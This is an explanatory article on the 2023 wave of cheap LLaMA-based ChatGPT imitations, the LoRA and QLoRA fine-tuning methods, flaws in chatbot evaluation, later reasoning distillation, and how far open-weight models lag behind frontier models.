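# The 2023 Alpaca replication wave and the "no moat" thesis

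## How the cheap chatbots were made

In the spring of 2023 several university groups and a start-up turned LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released in February, into chatbots resembling OpenAI's ChatGPT. The final training runs cost a few hundred dollars or less. Stanford's Alpaca appeared in March, GPT4All, Vicuna and Koala followed within about three weeks, and Guanaco came out in May. In a memo that leaked shortly before Guanaco's release, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against such models, meaning a competitive advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. How far that argument holds depends partly on what the few hundred dollars paid for.

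### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to predict what text comes next. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download; in 2023 many people called such models "open source". ChatGPT is a closed model, meaning that OpenAI keeps the weights and outsiders use the model through a website or an API, which lets programs send prompts to OpenAI's computers and get answers back. LLaMA started out between the two, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers, but they soon leaked.

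Nearly all the computation goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four base models, with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The team pretrained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, all from public sources, mostly web pages. This was far more text than usual for models so small. The standard advice was to use about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion weights, which gives the best result for a fixed training budget. Meta's researchers cared more about the cost of running the model afterwards, and they found that the 7-billion model kept improving even past a trillion tokens. The 13-billion model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion weights,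 on most benchmarks, and a university lab could run it because it needed only a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation.

A base model continues text rather than answering requests. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that the base GPT-3 "basically cannot follow human instructions at all". It produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point. The remedy is fine-tuning, a much shorter round of further training on a smaller dataset. This is called instruction tuning when the dataset pairs requests with good answers. Fine-tuning can matter more than a model's size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model fine-tuned on human feedback to those of the untuned 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

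Meta released LLaMA without instruction tuning, though its largest version handled instructions better than GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues noted that the 65-billion-parameter model could already follow basic instructions, and that a very small amount of fine-tuning improved it further. The base model was good, but developers still needed data to fine-tune it. OpenAI had collected demonstrations from people, which is slow and expensive. The alternative is imitation, which means fine-tuning one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often call this distillation.

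### Alpaca

The Stanford team took its method of generating data from *Self-Instruct*. Wang and colleagues had written 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. Their program drew eight instructions at a time from this pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and prompted GPT-3 to continue the list. GPT-3 then produced an input and an answer for each new instruction. A filter removed instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones or mentioned pictures or graphs, and the program added the rest to the pool for the next round. This yielded about 52,000 instructions, but when one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, he judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Even wrong answers in the right format apparently help a model learn how to respond to instructions, since fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a set of unseen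 tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with an early InstructGPT at 40.8.

*Self-Instruct* trained GPT-3 on its own output. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, instead generated its training data with text-davinci-003, a better OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. They kept the 175 seed tasks from *Self-Instruct*, simplified the pipeline, and got 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 in API fees.

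The training was ordinary supervised learning. The program gives the model an instruction, compares the model's predictions with the dataset's answer token by token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely. Alpaca's training adjusted all the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. It took three hours on eight of Nvidia's 80 GB A100 data-centre GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours, for which most cloud companies charged less than $100. Most of the $600 total was therefore the fee to OpenAI.

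### What the successors changed

Vicuna learned from whole conversations, rather than the single questions and answers used to train Alpaca. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement by a team from Berkeley and four other institutions, the data were about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The conversations were free, and real users had written the requests. The team cleaned up the formatting, removed some inappropriate or poor samples, and split long conversations into pieces. It also raised the maximum text length in training from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. The team computed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the chatbot's turns, so the model learned to produce ChatGPT's side of a conversation but not the user's.

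Training Vicuna-13B took a day on eight A100 GPUs. The advertised $300 cost depended on spot instances, which are spare cloud capacity that the provider can take back at any time, and on software that restarted the job elsewhere when that happened. LMSYS estimated that training would have cost around $1,000 without them.

*Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023), also from Berkeley, tested whether a broader mixture of training data would help. The team started with about 60,000 ShareGPT dialogues and kept 30,000 after removing duplicates and non-English dialogues. They added about 87,000 question-and-answer pairs from a collection that compares human answers with ChatGPT's, as well as the Alpaca data and several other public datasets. Three of the public datasets recorded which of two responses people had preferred. So that the model could learn from the worse responses too, the team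 labelled every response in these three with a marker such as "a helpful answer" or "an unhelpful answer", and then always prompted the finished model with the positive marker. Adding the Alpaca data and the other public datasets brought no gain. A version trained only on the ShareGPT dialogues and the comparison collection did slightly better in the team's user study, although the difference may have been chance.

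For *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues at the start-up Nomic AI sent about a million prompts from public datasets to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, in one week of March. They discarded refusals and malformed answers, which left 806,199 prompt-response pairs. They then dropped one entire source because its prompts drew short, nearly identical replies, which left 437,605 pairs. GPT4All was the first of these chatbots to use LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

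Guanaco, from the University of Washington, was the only one of the five chatbots that did not imitate OpenAI's. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, trained it on only 9,209 examples from OASST1, a collection that Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, had built with more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations and ranked competing replies, and the Guanaco team kept the top-ranked reply at each step. The full collection was not entirely human-written. It has 8,576 synthetic messages out of 161,443, and Kilcher and colleagues admitted that some volunteers may have pasted in automated text, although the rules forbade the use of GPT models. Dettmers and colleagues found that Guanaco's 9,000 conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a large collection of academic language tasks,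 which suggests that the amount of data was not the main factor.

| Model (2023) | Base model | Training data | Method | Hardware and time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (March) | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuning of all weights | 8 A100s, 3 hours | Under $100, plus under $500 for data |
| GPT4All (March) | LLaMA 7B | 437,605 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo | LoRA | 8 A100s, 8 hours | $100 for the final run |
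| Vicuna (March) | LLaMA 13B | About 70,000 ShareGPT conversations | Fine-tuning of all weights, loss on the chatbot's turns only | 8 A100s, 1 day | About $300 |
| Koala (April) | LLaMA 13B | 30,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 87,000 human and ChatGPT answers, public datasets | Fine-tuning with quality markers | 8 A100s, 6 hours | Under $100 |
| Guanaco (May) | LLaMA 7B to 65B | 9,209 OASST1 conversations | QLoRA | 65B: one 48 GB GPU, 24 hours; 33B: one 24 GB GPU, under 12 hours | No dollar figure |

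### LoRA: training a small add-on

Ordinary fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model, because the training program stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, saves memory by reducing the number of adjustable weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021), two years before Alpaca.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A layer takes its input X, a row of numbers for each token, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning all the weights could change every entry of W. Hu's team guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than W itself. In mathematical terms it has low rank, which means that one can write it as the product of two thin matrices. LoRA therefore keeps W fixed and computes

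Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where Y is the layer's output, s is a fixed scaling number, and L₁ and L₂ are the thin matrices, the only part that training adjusts. Their shared inner dimension is the rank.

In the smallest LLaMA, a typical matrix W is 4096 by 4096 and holds 16.8 million weights. With rank 8, L₁ is 4096 by 8 and L₂ is 8 by 4096, so the add-on has 65,536 entries, one for every 256 weights in W. One of the two matrices starts as all zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, one can either add sL₁L₂ to W, which has the same shape, and run the model as fast as before, or keep the add-on as a separate small file. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the storage for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB.

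LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. Training sped up by only about 25%, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. LoRA therefore helps mostly by allowing fine-tuning on hardware with less memory. It does not explain the low cost of Alpaca and Vicuna, whose makers fine-tuned all the weights.

*Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, 2025) described wide adoption of the technique for LLaMA models, and researchers still build variants of it, such as *BaLoRA* (2026).

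### QLoRA: fitting 65 billion weights on one GPU

Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory, about as much as ten A100s have. That is roughly 12 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and eight for running averages kept by the optimizer, the part of the program that makes the adjustments. LoRA removes nearly all of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, but the weights still take 130 GB, too much for any single GPU of the time. QLoRA shrinks the weights through quantization, which means storing each one with fewer bits.

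Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. The program takes the weights in blocks of 64, divides each block by its largest absolute value to bring all the weights between −1 and 1, and rounds each result to the nearest of 16 permitted values. It keeps the divisor, called the block's quantization constant, to undo the scaling later. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.05, a weight of 0.012 is scaled to 0.24 and rounded to 0.246, which the program later converts back to 0.0123. Small blocks limit the effect of outliers, because an unusually large weight reduces precision only for the other 63 weights in its block.

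The weights of a trained network roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so evenly spaced values would waste bits because those near the ends would rarely be used. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format called 4-bit NormalFloat, which spaces its 16 values so that each is expected to represent an equal share of the weights. The gaps are under 0.1 near zero and around 0.3 at the ends, and zero is one of the values. In tests on models of up to 13 billion weights, this format reduced the accuracy of text prediction less than ordinary 4-bit integers or 4-bit floating-point numbers did.

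The quantization constants also take up memory. Storing one 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization quantizes these constants too, storing them in 8 bits each, in blocks of 256, with one 32-bit constant per block. This cuts the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or 0.127 bits per weight. For a model with 65 billion weights, that saves about 3 GB, which matters on a 48 GB card.

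Memory use also jumps when a batch contains a long text. Paged optimizers handle this by moving the optimizer's data into the computer's main memory when the GPU runs out, and back when the next update needs it. Without them, the 33-billion-parameter model would not quite fit on a 24 GB consumer card.

During training, the program converts each 4-bit matrix back to 16 bits only when it needs the matrix for a multiplication. It passes the error signal through the fixed weights to the LoRA add-on, which stays in 16 bits. The full method cuts training memory for the 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB.

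Despite the rounding, QLoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning of all weights on models of up to 3 billion weights, and it matched 16-bit LoRA on a broad multiple-choice test on models of 7 to 65 billion. To match them, QLoRA needed LoRA add-ons on every linear layer (every layer of the XW kind), whereas common practice had put them on only some. The rank made no difference. The team did not have the resources to compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion weights, so it is plausible but unproven that the two perform equally well at those sizes.

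### What the prices left out

Every fine-tuning run in the table started from a pretrained base model that its users got for free. Pretraining LLaMA-13B took 135,168 GPU-hours, or about $270,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Fine-tuning it into Vicuna cost $300 and took 0.14% as many GPU-hours. Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 GPU-hours, compared with 82,432 for pretraining its base model. Pretraining the 65-billion-parameter base model for the largest Guanaco took just over a million GPU-hours, or about $2 million at the same rate.

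Proportions like these were normal. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) put the supervised fine-tuning of OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT at about 0.1% of its pretraining compute. In 2023 people outside the large companies could do this kind of fine-tuning too, because they had a strong base model and could get training data from OpenAI's own products.

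The pretraining figures understate what LLaMA cost because they cover only the final runs. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the models used 2,638 megawatt-hours over about five months, of which the four final runs used 777. Under their assumptions about power use, the total is equivalent to about 6 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at $2 an hour, not including salaries.

GPT4All shows the same pattern on a small scale. The released model costs $100 to train, but over about four days of work the project spent $800 on rented GPUs, including failed runs, and $500 on OpenAI's API. A later paper by Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023), also titled *GPT4All*, lists this $1,300 as research and development. The Guanaco team trained more than 1,000 models during its study.

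Guanaco's training data, OASST1, was also free. Volunteers completed over 625,000 writing, labelling and ranking tasks to create it. At a dollar a task, their work would have cost more than twice as much as pretraining LLaMA-13B.

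## How close they came to ChatGPT

In their developers' own tests, Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Guanaco each roughly tied with an OpenAI model. GPT4All's developers compared it only with a LoRA version of Alpaca. Harder, more specific tests soon showed a wide gap between these models and ChatGPT, especially in factual knowledge and mathematics.

### The claims of near-parity

In a blind comparison, Alpaca's five student authors preferred its answers 90 times and those of text-davinci-003, the source of its training data, 89 times. The prompts came from the *Self-Instruct* test set and covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who acknowledged that their test might be too small and too narrow. They also noticed that Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said that the capital of Tanzania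 was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to judge Vicuna. The team put 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, to several chatbots, and GPT-4 compared the answers two at a time, scoring each out of ten. Vicuna totaled 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, and LMSYS advertised more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with a footnote that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55% of the questions, and even the untuned LLaMA-13B, which often fails to follow instructions at all, got 74% of Vicuna's total when the two were compared (513 points against 694).

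Geng and colleagues tested Koala with human judges and more realistic prompts. About 100 crowd workers compared its answers with ChatGPT's on 180 requests that real users had posted online, and Koala won or tied in over half the cases. The researchers left out coding requests because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably. That was reasonable, but it removed a subject in which these chatbots were weak.

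The 65-billion-weight Guanaco had the most impressive figure, 99.3% of ChatGPT's total score, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Dettmers and colleagues tested it on Vicuna's 80 questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Why these scores misled

GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer it read first. Guanaco 65B scored 96.7% when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when its own did, and the 99.3% is the average of the two. For a version of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data, the order changed the score by 15 points. The Vicuna team later measured this bias directly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They used GPT-3.5 to generate two similar answers to each question and showed them to GPT-4 in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and in 30% it chose whichever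 answer came first.

The table that contains Guanaco's score also shows identical results in every score column for Vicuna-13B and Open Assistant, a 33-billion-weight model. This looks like a copying error, so neither model's figure there is reliable.

Vicuna's 80 questions are also too few to rank similar chatbots. When Dettmers and colleagues had crowd workers judge answers to them, ChatGPT came seventh out of eight, and the smallest Guanaco came third, just ahead of a version almost five times its size. On a larger set of 953 prompts, with GPT-4 judging, ChatGPT came second, narrowly ahead of the largest Guanaco. The researchers could not agree among themselves on which answers were better and concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were untrustworthy.

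The questions were also too easy. Zheng and colleagues wrote a harder set, MT-bench, of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39 out of 10 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, averaged 7.94, so Vicuna's share of ChatGPT's score fell from 92% to 80%. The gap depended heavily on the subject. In head-to-head comparisons with other models, Vicuna won 47.5% of the time on humanities questions, not far behind GPT-3.5's 53.8%. In mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0% and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

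GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics. In a test with ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. The wrong answers it was judging had apparently misled it. When the team first had GPT-4 work out its own answer and then gave it that answer as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless defended GPT-4 as a substitute for human judges. With ties excluded, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But agreement with people only helps if people prefer correct answers, and style can sway them too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a 2026 paper on testing AI applications, still lists a preference for a confident tone, even in wrong answers, among the known biases of AI judges.

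### The False Promise study

After building Koala, Geng and colleagues suspected that small models pick up the confident style of larger ones before matching their accuracy. In May 2023 the seven members of the Koala team and one colleague published a thorough test of this idea, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023). They trained a series of ChatGPT imitations, varying the amount of data and the base model separately.

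The team's main dataset resembled those of Vicuna and Koala. It combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform. The team fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models and the much weaker GPT-2 on up to 150 million tokens of this data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the results with ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model improved them.

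The team also ran three standard benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; HumanEval, a programming test; and Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge of the kind found in Wikipedia. Imitation did not improve scores on any of them, however much data the team added, and sometimes lowered them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation and 15% after, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

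Narrow imitation worked much better. Starting from ten question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, the team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more and trained only on those. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose to 27%, closing 7 points of the 11-point gap between the untuned model and ChatGPT. Some of this gain, and some of the drops after training on ShareGPT conversations, may have come from the form of the answers rather than from knowledge. The benchmark counts only exact matches, and models trained on the narrow dataset learn to answer in a few words, while those trained on ShareGPT learn to give longer replies. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drops to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

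To find out why the crowd workers had been so generous, the team measured how closely each model's answers resembled ChatGPT's in style. They used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Resemblance to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | After 20 million tokens of imitation | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
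| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap (score) | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models sounded almost exactly like ChatGPT, whether or not they were right. One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms, a family of machine-learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation's was completely wrong, but a crowd worker who did not know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart. Some of the copied style was useful, since the imitation models also learned to decline unpleasant requests as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic.

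Gudibande and colleagues' explanation for the results was that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, which uses over a thousand times more text than they had for imitation. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to use knowledge it already has. Imitating a better model may even do harm, because some of the better model's answers contain facts the imitator never learned, and training on them teaches it to guess. The researchers therefore advised open-model developers to build better base models rather than collect more of ChatGPT's output.

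They also named three things that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT's pretraining data might have included some of the test questions, which would make the gap look larger than it was. They had trained only on ChatGPT's answers, and had not tried using ChatGPT to give feedback on the student model's own attempts. Their data collection was also simple, and better-chosen prompts might have achieved more.

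### Results from other benchmarks

The company behind GPT4All published scores for dozens of models on seven tests of common sense and reasoning. In Anand and colleagues' table, the untuned LLaMA-13B averages 63.0, Vicuna-13B 63.1 and Koala-13B 62.0. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 averages 75.7. Alpaca did slightly better than its 7-billion-parameter base model, with 62.5 against 61.0, and the original GPT4All slightly worse, with 60.3.

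Guanaco followed the same pattern, even though its training data came from volunteers rather than ChatGPT. The 65-billion-parameter version scored 62.2% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the untuned LLaMA of the same size. This suggests the limit came less from copying ChatGPT than from how little knowledge a model gains from any short round of fine-tuning on conversations.

Zheng and colleagues' Vicuna-13B scored 52.1% on MMLU, up from 47.0% for its base model, which closed about a fifth of the gap to GPT-3.5's 70.0%. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version on datasets of different sizes, and its style improved with much less data than its knowledge did. About 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, and the full dataset, with 77 times as many tokens, raised it only to 6.00. On MMLU, the small dataset raised the score only from 35.2% to 37.3%, while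 the full one raised it to 47.1%.

With enough data, imitation could add some measurable ability, which contradicts the flat MMLU results of Gudibande and colleagues. The two teams used different data and training settings, and it is unclear which explains the disagreement. Even in the more favourable results, most of the gap to GPT-3.5 remained.

### Imitating worked reasoning

The chatbots of spring 2023 learned mainly from finished answers. A model can also learn from worked solutions, in which a teacher model writes out its reasoning before answering. Microsoft made an early attempt at this in June 2023 with Orca, a LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on explanations from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The approach worked much better in 2025, when developers had stronger open-weight base models and teachers that reasoned at length.

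The Chinese company DeepSeek first produced such a teacher by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an early version's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on correct solutions from the finished R1 model. These models outperformed their original makers' instruction-tuned versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-weight version also beat a model of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning. Small models can apparently copy ways of reasoning that they would not discover by trial and error.

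In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) traces that reasoning to Google's Gemini. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from adding the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue and raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%.

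A thousand examples can hardly have taught the model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from this experiment that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. A later study, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), supports that reading. The team had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, then fine-tuned several base models on either the 22,222 solutions with the right final answer or the 25,778 with a wrong one. On maths benchmarks, the models trained only on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones.

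The students did more than memorise the solutions. One became about 21 percentage points more accurate on a set of problems after training on wrong solutions to them. In another experiment, students trained only on problems they could already solve improved about as much as students trained on a random selection. Yu and colleagues concluded that students mainly learn habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long argument going, and apply them to knowledge they already have. The main teacher in the study was far less capable than the best models of its time, but the researchers saw the same pattern with other teachers.

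The 2023 conclusion that imitation improves style but not ability was therefore too broad. Working through problems step by step is in a sense also a style, but it helps a model solve more of them. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning mostly draws out what pretraining has put in still holds. Imitation achieves much more with a strong base model, and it remains a poor way to add facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) indicates that longer reasoning does not make up for missing facts either.

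The student's own ability also sets limits in mathematics. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a Llama model of 3 billion weights and three closed teachers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the student scored 0.76% untuned, 3.43% after training on answers alone and between 52% and 55% after training on the teachers' reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, it scored 11.25% after training on answers alone and only 12% to 16% after training on the teachers' reasoning. The gains may not carry over to other subjects. In one experiment in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student that learned mathematics from a teacher improved on several kinds of maths problem, including problems in another language, but its coding hardly changed.

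## The Google memo and whether leading companies could keep an advantage

The Google memo became public on 4 May 2023, three weeks before Gudibande and colleagues showed how little the imitation models had learned. An anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). SemiAnalysis had verified that the memo was genuine, but stressed that it was one employee's opinion, which the firm did not share.

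The next day Bloomberg named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) reported in *‘We have no secret sauce’* that Sernau had posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April, and that colleagues had since shared it thousands of times. At least part of the published version must be later, because its timeline of events runs to 15 April. But the main text describes the early March leak of LLaMA as "barely a month" in the past, so Sernau probably wrote it in early April and extended the timeline later.

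The timeline also misdates Vicuna to 19 March. LMSYS announced the model on 30 March, so the error made progress look faster than it was. On the day the memo was published, Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, described its chart of the scores GPT-4 had given to several chatbots. Alpaca reached 76% of ChatGPT's score and Vicuna reached 92%, supposedly one week later but actually 17 days later.

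### The argument

Sernau expected open models to overtake both Google's and OpenAI's unless the companies changed course. His case rested on five claims:

- Small models improve faster than large ones. A LoRA add-on costs about $100 and takes less than a day to train, so almost anyone can try out an idea, and the many small gains soon outweigh a large model's head start.
- These gains add up. One person can teach a model to follow instructions and others can add dialogue, reasoning or the use of tools, so nobody has to pay for pretraining again.
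- Small, carefully chosen datasets work better than large ones.
- Google cannot keep its methods secret, because its researchers regularly leave for other companies.
- People will not pay for a restricted model when a free one without restrictions is about as good.

Sernau's precedent was image generation, where Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone could download and adapt, had quickly become more influential than OpenAI's DALL-E. He left open whether language models would go the same way, but he already considered the best open chatbots "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He based this on Koala's user study and on Vicuna's score, although he called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect.

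The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett. In *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, Daniel (2023) listed patents, a well-known brand, a high cost of entry and lower costs through size as possible moats. Buffett cared most about how long an advantage would last. Sernau wrote mainly about technology and the cost of entry, and much less about size or brand.

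Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, confirmed in July 2023 that the memo was real. In an interview with The Verge, *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (2023), he said that he had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions. He did not answer it point by point, but elsewhere in the interview he described AI as entering an engineering phase that required huge resources, including computing power. He said that nobody knew whether progress would come from larger models or new ideas, and that an organisation of Google's size could invest heavily in both.

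### Whether cheap improvements added up

Sernau was right about the mathematics of LoRA. The sum of two rank-8 add-ons can have rank 16, and 512 of them could in principle make any change to a 4096-by-4096 matrix. But someone still has to find a useful change, and short fine-tuning runs on conversations add little knowledge. An add-on also works only with the base model it was trained on, so a new base model makes all the earlier add-ons obsolete. Sernau saw this as a reason to avoid retraining. Developers of open models retrained anyway, because they valued a better base model more than the accumulated add-ons.

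The open-weight models that came closest to the frontier were therefore large and expensive. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) called it by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 that October. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and fill 18 of the A100 GPUs used to train Alpaca, whereas Guanaco had fitted on one 48 GB card. Sernau had written that the barrier to entry was now "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", which was true of fine-tuning but not of building a leading model.

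However, more training computation did not always produce a better model. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 22 points higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023, with what Epoch AI estimates was roughly a quarter of the training computation. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This supports Sernau's view that small models improve quickly, but not his view that they overtake large ones, because the frontier has advanced by then.

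His claim about data holds for fine-tuning, as Guanaco and s1 showed with their small training sets. For pretraining, however, developers of open models used increasingly large datasets. According to the same list, training data per active weight (the weights a model uses for any one token) has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as Meta used for the largest LLaMA.

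### How far behind the open models were

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in the summer of 2024.

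Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of 2026 and found a lag of four months, or 8 index points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model had not been significantly better. To test significance, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials, which is a lenient standard. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

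Epoch gave two reasons why even this might be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, so counting from the end of training would have added seven months to its lead. Open developers also wait before releasing their models, which would cancel out part of the difference.

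The newest figure, from 3 December 2026, is a lag of 93 days. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On that index the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so figures taken on release days understate the usual lag. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For hacking skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months in October.

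Cloutier and colleagues returned to the question for SemiAnalysis in August 2026. They described a repeating cycle in which a closed company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. An open-weight model did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. Matching o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, took 8.5 months, and overtaking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of an era of AI agents, took 4.8 months. They concluded that the time to catch up roughly halves with each cycle.

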